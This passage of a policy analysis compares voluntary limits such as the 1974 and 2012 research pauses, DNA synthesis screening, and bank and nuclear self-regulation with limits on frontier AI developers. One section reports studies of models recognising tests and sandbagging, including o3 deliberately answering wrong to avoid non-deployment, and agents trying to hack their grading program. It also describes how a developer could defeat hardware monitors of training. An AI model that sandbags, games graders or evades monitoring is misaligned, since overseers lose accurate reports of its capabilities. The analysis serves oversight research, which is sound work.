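NIH made compliance with the guidelines a condition of its grants. Universities depended heavily on that money, so their administrators had good reason to watch their scientists. In 1980 Martin Cline, of the University of California, Los Angeles, treated two patients abroad with recombinant DNA without his university's approval. He lost several grants as a result.

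NIH had no such leverage over companies funded by investors, like Genentech, which Boyer helped found in 1976. Members of Congress introduced bills to cover industry, but none passed, so NIH could only invite companies to comply. Cambridge, Massachusetts, closed this legal gap within its borders in 1977 by requiring everyone doing recombinant DNA research, including companies, to follow the guidelines. OODA Loop's *Beneath the Biotech Boom* adds that scientists developed the Asilomar ideas for academic research, and that standards for the industry's products came later.

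Baskin, Gatter and colleagues (2016), in *Self-Regulation of Science*, take the history of the first guidelines as evidence that scientists can regulate themselves. That is a fair description of the pause and much of the drafting, but from 1976 NIH, a government agency, could withdraw a violator's funding. NIH was also in the awkward position of promoting the research it oversaw. It relaxed the guidelines quickly in the early 1980s, as the feared accidents did not happen. The pause and the guidelines probably set the field back by two or three years at most.

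### The influenza pause of 2012

In 2011 the public learned that two teams, led by Ron Fouchier in the Netherlands and Yoshihiro Kawaoka at the University of Wisconsin, had altered H5N1 bird flu so that it spread through the air between ferrets. In January 2012 Fouchier, Kawaoka and other influenza researchers announced a 60-day pause. According to *Transmission studies resume for avian flu* (Fouchier, García-Sastre and colleagues, 2013), the pause covered any work that would make highly pathogenic H5N1 more transmissible in mammals. The researchers wanted to use the pause to explain the benefits and safety of their work to the public, and to give governments and funders time to review their policies (Science News, *H5N1 influenza research moratorium ends*).

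The pause was planned for 60 days but lasted from 20 January 2012 to 23 January 2013, about six times as long. *Research moratorium on modified H5N1 viruses ends* (CIDRAP News, 2013) reports that 40 scientists who had joined the pause endorsed the letter ending it. The short planned length probably made the pause easier to sign, but the researchers were waiting for governments to act, which took longer than 60 days.

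The H5N1 flu researchers ended their pause country by country. They wrote in a letter, quoted in MDedge's *H5N1 flu researchers lift self-imposed moratorium*, that the pause's aims "have been met in some countries and are close to being met in others". Breindl (2013), in *Post-Discussion, Scientists End Voluntary Avian Flu Moratorium*, quotes the main exception, that nobody should restart in a country that had not yet decided the conditions for such research. The United States had not, and KFF's *Voluntary Moratorium On H5N1 Research Ends; Fate Of U.S.-Funded Research Unknown* reflects the resulting uncertainty. The scientists thus left part of the decision to resume to each country, whereas OpenAI and Anthropic kept that decision for themselves in 2026.

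Collins and Fauci, who then ran NIH and its infectious-disease institute, praised the researchers for allowing time for thought. But both teams had finished the disputed experiments before the pause began. The journals at first planned to leave out some details, then published both papers in full in the spring and summer of 2012, while the pause was still in force. The pause prevented new experiments for a year but did not stop the existing results from spreading.

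The US government later imposed longer limits through its funding. It stopped funding certain experiments of this kind on influenza and two coronaviruses from October 2014 to December 2017. In July 2026 it barred federal funding for "dangerous gain-of-function research", meaning work that could give a biological agent specified dangerous properties and cause serious harm to society. According to Mondaq's *New Federal Policy Prohibits Certain Gain-of-Function Research And Restricts Certain International Projects* (2026), violators can lose federal funding for up to five years. As in 1976, private laboratories that take no federal money are largely outside the policy's scope.

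### How DNA companies screen orders and customers

A gene-synthesis company makes DNA to a customer's sequence and ships it. Screening customers limits access, much like Anthropic's vetting of Mythos users, except that the company can't revoke access once it has shipped the DNA.

The industry had practical reasons to begin screening. A 2004 law made unauthorised synthesis of the smallpox virus a crime with a minimum sentence of 25 years, and its wording was so broad that companies feared breaking it by accident. In 2006 a *Guardian* reporter bought a small piece of smallpox DNA and had it delivered to a London address. *The evolution of the United States nucleic acid screening policies* (Epstein, Williams and Sharkey, 2026) reports that the companies which organised that summer wanted to prevent misuse and to lobby for sensible rules before anything bad happened.

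In 2009 gene synthesis companies disagreed over how to screen orders. A group of German companies wanted human experts to review suspicious orders. Two of the largest manufacturers, GeneArt and DNA2.0, proposed a faster and cheaper check in which software alone would compare orders with a continually updated list of worrying sequences. Critics called this less effective than what many companies already did, and its backers withdrew it within months. Both manufacturers then joined three others in founding the International Gene Synthesis Consortium, whose protocol kept human review. Competition did not lower the standard in this case, perhaps because a few large companies dominated the market and all of them feared a scandal.

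Under the consortium's protocol, software compares each order with databases of dangerous pathogens and toxins. If it finds a match, an expert accepts the order, refuses it, or asks for more information about the customer. Companies check every customer's name against government lists. They supply DNA from regulated pathogens only to laboratories with a legitimate use for it, and they keep records for eight years.

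### The share of the market covered

In its founding announcement, *World's Top Gene Synthesis Companies Establish Tough Biosecurity Screening Protocol*, the International Gene Synthesis Consortium claimed that its five members had about 80% of world gene synthesis capacity. Yassif, of the Nuclear Threat Initiative (NTI), a security organisation in Washington, also estimates the members' market share at 80% and infers that about one order in five probably goes unscreened. That inference assumes that no company outside the consortium screens its orders, so the true proportion may be lower.

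Screening looks far less common when measured by number of companies instead of market share. Zakaria, Peresson and colleagues (2026), in *Compounding asymmetries in nucleic acid synthesis screening*, report that only 69 of more than 700 known suppliers have publicly identifiable screening, though some of the others may screen without advertising it. Market share is a good measure of how many ordinary orders are checked, but the number of companies that don't check matters more for a malicious buyer, who doesn't choose suppliers in proportion to their sales.

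Membership is also weak evidence that a company screens well. EBRC's *Security Screening in Synthetic DNA Synthesis* (2022) notes that companies must demonstrate their screening when they join the consortium, which then had 23 members, but don't have to pass a test again. In one published compliance test, which Zakaria and colleagues cite, 36 of 38 suppliers failed, including 12 of the 13 consortium members tested. A single test can't show how many other dangerous orders these companies would stop, but this one gives little reason to think members are much safer than non-members.

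The public can't easily pressure companies with weak screening, because a published list of them would help malicious buyers. *Our work to secure the bioscience supply chain* (Monrad, Janika and Tessa, 2026) sets out the 2030 goals of Sentinel Bio, a biosecurity funder. Sentinel Bio wants more than 80% of suppliers to screen both orders and customers, and 90% to identify dangerous sequences correctly in realistic tests. It also wants disclosures to leave a malicious buyer unsure which suppliers might let an order through.

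### What screening costs the companies that do it

Gammack, an executive in the industry, writes in *It's Not Safe to Leave Biosecurity to the Honor System* that screening is expensive, delays some orders and occasionally means turning away revenue, and that a company that skips it may win the order instead.

Screening has become a greater burden because DNA has become much cheaper, while expert labor has not. In a hypothetical example, a company spends an average of $10 per order on checks, which is 1% of the price of a $1,000 order. If competition pushes the price down to $100, the checks take 10%, which may be most of the profit. Companies told the US government in 2020 that screening had risen markedly as a share of total costs.

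This explains why many DNA companies now ask for regulation. In June 2026, leaders of American manufacturers signed an open letter calling for compulsory screening, alongside the heads of OpenAI, Anthropic, Google DeepMind and Microsoft AI (FAI, *In Support of Mandatory Nucleic Acid Synthesis Screening and Recordkeeping*, 2026). A law would impose the cost of screening on the DNA companies' competitors too. It might also favour large companies, which can spread the cost over more orders. *Nucleic acid synthesis screening at an inflection point* (Mehta and Hopkins, 2026) acknowledges this risk but supports a law.

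### The rules by the end of 2026

The US government issued voluntary screening guidance in 2010 and expanded it in 2023. In 2024 it told federally funded researchers that, from April 2025, they must buy synthetic DNA only from suppliers that declared they screened. President Trump withdrew the order behind that rule in January 2025 and in May demanded a replacement within 90 days. The White House issued the replacement on 5 November 2026, 15 months late.

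The new policy replaces suppliers' declarations with certification. NTI's *New U.S. DNA screening policy covers federal grantees. What about everyone else?* explains that the National Institute of Standards and Technology will verify screening tools and run surprise tests of the kind most suppliers have failed. The policy also covers machines that print DNA in a customer's own laboratory. These machines must generally refuse any job that a verified screener has not authorised. One researcher's violation can count against a whole institution. The policy takes full effect in October 2027.

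The policy still applies only to people and organisations that take federal research money. *A risk-based framework to guide oversight of nucleic acid constructs* puts the share of American human-pathogen research without federal funding at about 25%. A supplier that sells only to private customers can ignore the policy, and a future president can rewrite it. NIH left essentially the same gap in 1976. Two bills before Congress could close it. One, S. 3741, would have the Commerce Department require all gene-synthesis providers to screen orders and customers, according to Mondaq's *Senate Bill Would Establish Federal Biotechnology Security Framework* (2026).

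| Place | Measure | Whom it binds | Penalty |
|---|---|---|---|
| United States | Policy of November 2026 | Recipients of federal life-science funding, and suppliers that want to sell to them | Loss of funding, for up to five years |
| European Union | Biotech Act, proposed in December 2025 | All companies that make or sell synthetic DNA in the EU | Up to 5% of worldwide annual revenue |
| New Zealand | Gene Technology Bill, stalled | DNA suppliers | Offences for non-compliance |
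| United Kingdom | Guidance of October 2024 | Nobody | None |
| China | No national measure | Nobody, though some large companies belong to the consortium | None |

Mehta and Hopkins expect the EU to adopt its act in 2027. They argue that an American law covering every buyer could reduce the risk from roughly half the world's orders, because foreign suppliers would have to screen to keep American customers. That may be right for ordinary trade, but a buyer trying to avoid checks could still order from a company that doesn't sell to the United States.

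### A pause that ends and a duty that does not

The influenza laboratories that stopped research for 60 days knew one another, stopped together, and could estimate beforehand roughly what they would lose. A DNA company that promises to screen customers takes on a small expense with every order for as long as it stays in business, and competitors can undercut its prices. New companies can also enter the market at any time without making the same promise.

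A scientist keeping a research pause only has to recognise a type of experiment, while a company screening customers has to judge a stranger's identity and purpose. Companies sometimes judge wrongly, and an honest researcher whose order is refused may lose weeks. In 2010 US officials rejected a request for a way to appeal refusals, reasoning that companies already turned down orders for many reasons.

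One clear advantage of a standing duty is that nobody has to renew it every few months. Consortium members have been screening since 2009, whereas the influenza pause ended after a year even though some governments had not yet settled their rules. But a long-lasting duty needs repeated inspection, because a company can let its screening slip without anyone noticing, and most bad screening never leads to an attack.

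The pauses also worked partly because they gave public bodies time to take over. NIH had full guidelines ready within two years of the 1974 letter. DNA companies have waited much longer for a rule that binds their competitors. When the American policy takes full effect in October 2027, the consortium will be almost 18 years old, and suppliers with no federally funded customers will still be allowed to ship without screening.

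## What makes a limit on a model harder or easier to enforce

A DNA supplier that ships orders without screening benefits from its competitors' caution. New York's trust companies once benefited in the same way, and AI developers without safety frameworks do now. The table compares limits that firms and scientists accepted largely by choice.

| Case | What it limited | Unit | Who measured it | Sanction | Outsiders | How it ended |
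|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Anthropic's promise to stop, 2023 | Training and release without adequate safeguards | Capability thresholds | Anthropic | Bad publicity | Developers without such a promise | Anthropic removed it in February 2026 |
| Access to Mythos, Fable 5 and Astra, 2026 | Who could use which abilities | Approved users and blocked requests | The developers; for Fable 5, also the US government | Users could lose access; the June order threatened Anthropic with penalties | Makers of similar models | Still in force |
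| Training pauses, 2026 | Training runs | Days and weeks | The developers, with some outside checks | Bad publicity | Every rival that kept training | OpenAI ended its own; Anthropic's delay lasts until at least January 2027 |
| OpenAI's common limit, 2026 | Progress in pretraining | Log-perplexity | Undecided | None proposed | Any developer that declines | Not yet agreed |
| New York Clearing House, 1858 | Lending out deposits | Cash ÷ deposits | Member banks, subject to inspection | Suspension, expulsion, no emergency loans | Trust companies | Public rules gradually replaced it |
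| SEC programme, 2004 | Risk relative to capital | Capital ÷ risk-weighted assets | The banks' own models, under SEC review | Remedial action | Firms under other rules | The SEC closed it in 2008 |
| Responsible Care, 1989 | Pollution and unsafe practices | Management practices, without targets | Each company; outside certifiers from 2005 | Expulsion, unused in the early years | Most chemical companies | Continues |
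| INPO, 1979 | Unsafe reactor operation | Ratings from 1 to 5 | INPO's inspectors | Peer pressure and dearer insurance | None in the United States | Continues |
| Recombinant-DNA pause, 1974 | Two types of experiment | Type of experiment | Each scientist | Colleagues' disapproval | None known | Federal guidelines replaced it |
| Influenza pause, 2012 | Making H5N1 more transmissible | Type of experiment | Each laboratory | Colleagues' disapproval | None known | Researchers ended it country by country |
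| DNA screening, 2009 | Sales of dangerous sequences | Sequence matches and customer checks | Each supplier | Mainly reputation | Suppliers that do not screen | Continues |

In the eleven cases, limits tended to last where outsiders could gain little, as in nuclear power and the research pauses, and to give way where outsiders could take the business. But DNA screening has survived 17 years of competition from suppliers that do not screen, probably because screening costs far less than a halt would. The cases are too few and too different to establish a general rule.

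### Reading a ratio and inferring an ability

Two accountants with the same books will calculate nearly the same reserve ratio, and a bank that borrows overnight to improve its figure leaves a record of the loan. A leverage ratio is less certain because somebody must value the assets, and the investment banks' risk-weighted ratios were even less certain. But in each case an inspector can check the figure against the transactions. A prediction score such as log-perplexity can be checked almost as well, provided that developers correct for their different tokenizers.

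A limit on a model's capabilities is harder to enforce because testers have to infer them from a sample of tasks, and when they are wrong, they usually underestimate the model. A successful attack shows that the model is capable of it, but a failed one may only mean that the testers prompted it badly or gave up too soon. Suppose a model would succeed at some attack in 1% of attempts. Testers who try it 50 times have about a 60% chance (0.99⁵⁰) of never seeing it succeed, whereas criminals who try it 10,000 times can expect about 100 successes.

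A model can also distort a test's result if it recognizes the test and behaves differently. In *Large Language Models Often Know When They Are Being Evaluated*, Needham, Edkins and colleagues (2025) asked models to tell transcripts of tests from transcripts of real use. On a scale where 0.5 is guessing and 1 is perfect, Google's Gemini 2.5 Pro scored 0.83, compared with 0.92 for people. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* concluded that it had become more common for models to make this distinction.

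Recognising a test matters most if the model then behaves differently. In *Stress Testing Deliberative Alignment for Anti-Scheming Training*, Schoen, Nitishinskaya and colleagues (2025) placed OpenAI's o3 in a scenario where, according to a document, a model scoring above 50% on a chemistry test would not be deployed. In one run, o3 reasoned that it should get some answers wrong on purpose. Further training made such covert behaviour much rarer but also made the models more likely to notice they were being tested, so the improvement was hard to interpret.

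A model may also target the software that scores it. According to *We Must Pace the Frontier* (Amodei, 2026), OpenAI's agents tried to hack into their grading program during the July 2026 attack on Hugging Face.

Fining a developer does not deter its model from deliberately failing a test, and the developer may report the false score in good faith. Bankers also manipulate measurements, but the law can punish a banker who falsifies accounts.

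Inspectors can partly overcome a model's deliberate underperformance on tests by training it further. In *Auditing Games for Sandbagging* (Taylor, Black and colleagues, 2025), one team trained some models to underperform, and another team could not reliably identify them. However, training an underperforming model on a single correct example of the task restored its full performance. This second result is more useful for enforcing a threshold, because an inspector needs to know what the model can do more than whether it was hiding it. The method might not work on a model that had learned to hide its abilities without anyone training it to.

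### What outsiders can see and what a developer can take back

The Partial Test Ban Treaty of 1963 prohibited nuclear tests in the atmosphere, in space and under water, but allowed them underground, where other countries could not reliably detect them. The New Indian Express' *Who gets to set AI's speed?* uses the treaty to criticise Amodei's hope for a speed limit on AI that improves AI. Amodei's precedent for such a limit is the SALT agreements, which capped missiles. The article argues that satellites can count missile launchers, but that a data centre training a new model looks the same from outside as one answering questions about recipes.

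A limit on public release is easier to enforce than a limit on internal use because outsiders can detect violations more easily, just as they can detect atmospheric nuclear tests more easily than underground ones.

Some breaches are also harder to undo than others. A bank that falls below its reserve ratio can stop lending and may be back above it within days. A developer can withdraw a hosted model even faster but cannot recall published weights, so Alaga and Schuett advise developers who join a coordinated pause not to publish the weights of their most advanced models.

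A thief who copies a model's weights still needs somewhere to run them. Solicitors Journal notes that a leading model usually requires data-centre hardware, which most criminals can't get but a state can. This gives the developer some protection for now, though smaller models, which need less hardware, keep getting better.

Even if a model is hosted, limiting or withdrawing access to it does not remove what a rival's model has already learned from its answers through distillation. In February 2026, Anthropic accused three Chinese developers of using about 24,000 fraudulent accounts to collect more than 16 million exchanges with Claude, according to NDTV Profit's *16 AI Models In One Month*.

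### Who could shut out a developer

The Clearing House controlled something its members needed every morning, but no association of AI developers has comparable control over its members. If the Frontier Model Forum expelled a company, that company could keep training and selling models, so any comparable pressure would have to come from its suppliers, customers or staff.

Chip suppliers come closest to having that power. *How to Catch a GPU* (Koopmanschap and Barten, 2026) describes how few companies the chip supply depends on. The Taiwanese manufacturer TSMC makes almost all advanced processors and dominates the packaging that AI chips need. Three companies make the necessary high-speed memory, and only the Dutch company ASML makes the most advanced chip-printing machines. Any of these companies could seriously slow a developer's growth.

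Chip sellers have little reason to refuse a customer, because they earn money from every chip. If several agreed to refuse one, they could face the same competition law as developers who agree to pause. Refusing to sell new chips would also leave the developer with the chips it already has. Some proposals would address this with chips that stop working unless somebody renews their licence, or that an authority can switch off remotely.

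So far, governments have made the most use of restrictions on chip sales, and they have aimed them at countries. In the summer of 2026, the United States blocked sales of Nvidia's Blackwell chips to mainland China but let approved buyers there purchase the older H200 with a 25% surcharge, according to Hindustan Times' *Anthropic, Nvidia and Big AI*. Neither rule depended on whether the buyer kept a safety limit.

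A cloud provider could act faster than a chip maker, by switching off the computers a developer rents. But Amazon and Google both rent computers to Anthropic and own shares in it, and Microsoft has a similar relationship with OpenAI. If these providers punished a breach, they would lose a large customer and reduce the value of their own investment. Google and xAI also train models in data centres they own, so no outside provider can cut them off there. Cloud providers probably have more power over smaller developers and foreign ones that depend on rented computers.

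Insurers have less influence over AI developers than over nuclear utilities because no comparable federal rule requires developers to be insured, and a company worth around $1.3 trillion could raise the money to pay for most accidents. Congress could require developers to have insurance before releasing a powerful model, but insurers would have to judge how dangerous the model was using the same unreliable tests as everyone else.

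Large customers may well make limits harder to enforce. Solicitors Journal reports that AI vendors' standard terms put most of the risk of a government-ordered shutdown on the customer, but that a customer with a big enough contract can negotiate. It suggests asking for prompt resumption of service, lower fees if the vendor substitutes a weaker model, and a right to leave without penalty if the model becomes unavailable. These are sensible requests from a business that relies on AI, but if such terms also covered voluntary withdrawals, a developer would lose more money by holding a model back. A customer could instead demand a refund if the developer breaks its safety framework, though the customer would need some way to learn of the breach.

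Employees are more likely than outsiders to notice when a developer breaches a limit, because they see training and internal use as they happen. The engineers who reported sleeping operators at the Peach Bottom nuclear plant had the same advantage over visiting inspectors. But employees have less power to punish a breach. A researcher who resigns in protest may take valuable skills to a competitor with looser rules, and colleagues who own shares have a financial reason to stay quiet.

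### Checking training through the hardware

To verify a training limit, an inspector would need to find a developer's chips and then learn what they were being used for. Chips are easier to find in large data centres. Epoch AI, a research group that tracks AI computing, traced 15.7 million (about 78%) of the world's 20.2 million advanced AI chips to the companies that own them. Koopmanschap and Barten think that much of the remainder is traceable too, which would leave perhaps a million unaccounted for.

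Large data centres are easier to detect than small ones because satellite images can show their cooling equipment. A data centre with computing power equal to 10,000 of Nvidia's H100 chips uses about 10 megawatts (MW) and needs cooling towers or large chillers that are unusual on such a small building. In one test, software that examined satellite images found every data centre above 10 MW and missed all four below it. A data centre equal to 1,000 H100s has cooling equipment that looks like a supermarket's or a hospital's, and one with 100 chips fits in a 12-metre container.

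These results assume that nobody is hiding the site. Koopmanschap and Barten do not rule out a secret data centre with the computing power of 10,000 to 100,000 chips. The well-known American developers would find it hard to hide their main sites, but a developer could move a smaller project to a hidden site.

Kimpson (2026), in *Verifying Declared AI Workloads from GPU Supply Current*, clamped a current sensor to the power supply of a single Nvidia H200 to learn what the chip was doing. Answering requests and sitting idle counted as permitted, and training as forbidden. Kimpson fitted software to recordings of the permitted activity and had it flag anything that looked different. The recordings included no examples of training. This matters because a cheating developer may disguise training in ways the inspector has not anticipated. Kimpson cites earlier detectors, fitted to examples of training,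 that reached 97% to 98% accuracy, but the detection rate of one fell to 43% against a disguise that was not in its examples.

Kimpson's detector flagged at least 99.9% of the five-second stretches that contained training, including training disguised in five ways. It also caught all 188 episodes of training hidden among ordinary requests, typically within three seconds, and raised one false alarm in 8.8 hours of permitted work.

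Its main weakness is the recording of permitted work, which the inspector has to make on the developer's own chip. Kimpson showed that a developer could spoil the recording by secretly training while the inspector made it. Adding 18 stretches of training, or 90 seconds, to the 340 used to set the alarm level made the detector miss one form of hidden training completely. The inspector would get no warning, since the detector raised no extra alarms on permitted work and still caught more than 99% of undisguised training.

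The experiment also used only one chip and a model with 168 million parameters, which is tiny by commercial standards. If 10,000 chips each raised a false alarm every 8.8 hours, an inspector would get more than 1,100 false alarms an hour. Ignoring alarms from isolated chips would help, because a large training run uses thousands of chips at once. But developers that pause a large run usually keep smaller training experiments going, as Anthropic is doing, so the inspector would also have to tell permitted training from forbidden training. That is a harder problem, and Kimpson did not attempt it.

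Other researchers check the computation itself. *Bit-Exact AI Inference Verification Without Performance Tradeoffs* (Cankaya, 2026) shows that an auditor with the right records can reproduce a model's output bit for bit, even on a different type of Nvidia chip. Any difference would suggest that the developer had misreported its software or hardware. This works for running a finished model, but training is difficult to repeat so precisely with the software that large developers use, and mathematical proofs of how a model was trained still take too many resources for routine use, according to *OVIG* (2026).

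An inspector could also monitor the data centre's connections to the outside world. *Fingerprinting All AI Cluster I/O Without Mutually Trusted Processors* (2026) proposes a device that records all traffic in and out. The device would make it harder to get the results of secret training out without leaving evidence, though it would not stop the training itself.

In *Mechanisms to Verify International Agreements About AI Development*, Scher and Thiergart (2025) think that countries with strong political will could probably verify many agreements even very soon, but that most of the methods they examined need years of research first. In *An International Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial Superintelligence*, Scher and colleagues (2025) propose a cruder fallback for the meantime. If inspectors cannot tell what the chips are doing, the owner must switch them off, and inspectors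 check that they stay off. This would be reliable but very expensive, and a developer is unlikely to accept it voluntarily.

None of these methods shows why someone is using a model. They might help confirm that Anthropic has not started pretraining early, but they would not help confirm that it is keeping to its 14-day wait, because capability research and safety research can put the same load on a chip.

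### How far behind the outsiders are

Chinese developers are the most important group that an American pause would not bind. They released 16 models in one month of 2026, while Amodei was urging the industry to slow down. NDTV Profit reports that a DeepSeek engineer rejected Amodei's proposal because he did not trust Anthropic or OpenAI to keep advanced AI open and affordable. DeepSeek and its peers publish many of their models' weights, so when they catch up with American developers, anyone with suitable computers can run models with the same abilities.

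Estimates of the gap between Chinese and American models depend on the measure used. ChinaTalk's *If US AI slows down, what happens to Chinese AI?* cites Epoch's finding that Chinese models have trailed the best American ones by about seven months on average, judged by public release dates. ChinaTalk adds roughly two months because American companies often use their best models internally long before releasing them. Hindustan Times cites a Stanford report that puts the performance gap at only 2.7%. Both figures can be right, since gaining the last few points on a test may take many months.

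Chinese developers' progress depends partly on following American ones. The Institute for Progress (IFP), a Washington think tank, estimates that the leading American developers have about 16 times as much computing power as the Chinese ones, which by itself should put the Americans about 13 months ahead. It thinks distillation closes about half of that gap. ChinaTalk accordingly estimates that Chinese developers would be 13 or 14 months behind if they could not copy or learn from American work.

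Those figures give a rough range for how long an American pause could last before someone else reached the same point. If every American developer stopped and China carried on, Chinese developers might match today's best released models in about seven months, assuming they could keep copying until they caught up. If copying stopped helping them immediately, they might take as long as 13 or 14 months. The lead would last longer if American developers only slowed down. At half their current speed, and with Chinese progress unchanged, a seven-month lead would take 14 months to disappear.

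A developer that pauses alone has much less time, because its American rivals are closer behind than China is. A six-week pause would use up about a fifth of a seven-month lead over China, but nearly half of a three-month lead over an American rival.

ChinaTalk argues that slowing down would shrink the United States' lead less than many people assume. If American developers delay each release by six months, Chinese developers get new models to copy six months later, so their progress may be delayed by about as long. Limits on computing power would shrink the lead more, but perhaps not eliminate it. On IFP's figures, a 16-fold advantage in computing power, or four doublings, is worth 13 months. If each doubling counts equally, American developers who gave up half their computing power would eventually lose about three and a quarter months of their lead.

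This argument is weaker if Chinese developers can steal weights or get useful ideas without waiting for a release, and stronger if American companies can stop distillation. Anthropic says early evidence suggests that new safeguards have cut the data that distillers collect by 90% to 99%, but it expects distillers to find ways around them. Hiding a model's reasoning does little to stop distillers from copying its programming work, because customers must be able to see the code it writes and many of the actions it takes.

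The New Indian Express describes a mathematical model of a two-sided race by researchers at KU Leuven and the Future of Life Institute. The model casts some doubt on Amodei's plan to protect the American lead with tighter chip controls. In the model, when the leader pauses and the follower sprints to catch up, the follower stops sprinting only once its fear of a catastrophe grows, and losing chips does not increase that fear. A model with two players and four quantities cannot settle the matter, but it suggests that showing Chinese developers evidence of the danger could be as useful as denying them hardware.

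How long a pause stays useful also depends on its purpose. If Anthropic wants to stop its own agents from breaking into other companies' systems, even a short pause to repair its defences helps, whatever DeepSeek does. If the aim is to keep criminals from getting a hacking ability, a pause helps much less once someone publishes a model with that ability.

### Are developers easier to oversee than banks?

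Limits on AI developers should in some ways be easier to enforce than limits on banks. The United States has more than 4,000 insured banks, but only a handful of companies train its leading AI models. A developer also cannot move a large data centre, while a bank can change its balance sheet in an afternoon. Koopmanschap and Barten cite an estimate of 335 to 1,325 data centres above 10 MW worldwide, though that is probably an undercount. Inspectors could visit all of them if governments allowed it.

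Developers' computers can also record their own activity in far more detail than a bank's books record the bank's. Cankaya's method does something very like rerunning a model's past answers to check whether they come out the same, which no auditor can do with a bank's lending decisions from last year.

But records are useful only if somebody reads them. thezvi points out in *The Pacing of the Frontier* that OpenAI spent months training models that had access to what amounted to a shared message board, and discovered this only after the Hugging Face attack, even though it could have looked earlier and had a strong interest in knowing. Enforcement will also get harder as better training methods gradually reduce the computing power that a dangerous model requires. If 1 MW were enough, inspectors would have thousands more buildings to check, and satellites could no longer pick those buildings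 out.

A more serious problem with the banking comparison is penalties. *Okay, But Who Should Pace the Frontier?* (Karpf, 2026) objects to comparing embedded evaluators with bank supervisors, who have an effect only because the government can impose serious penalties on banks that ignore them. An evaluator who can publish findings but not penalize developers is more like INPO, the US nuclear industry's self-regulatory body, without the nuclear regulator behind it.

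AI developers also lack the shared liability for emergency loans that gave the Clearing House's members a reason to watch each other. If one developer has an accident, its rivals may suffer from the public reaction or new laws, but they may also win its customers.

Depositors are a further check on a bank because they can lose money if it takes too many risks, and they may withdraw their deposits at the first bad rumour. An AI developer's customers have much less at stake in its safety limits. If the developer breaks a limit to release a better model, its customers get that model, while most of the danger falls on other people.
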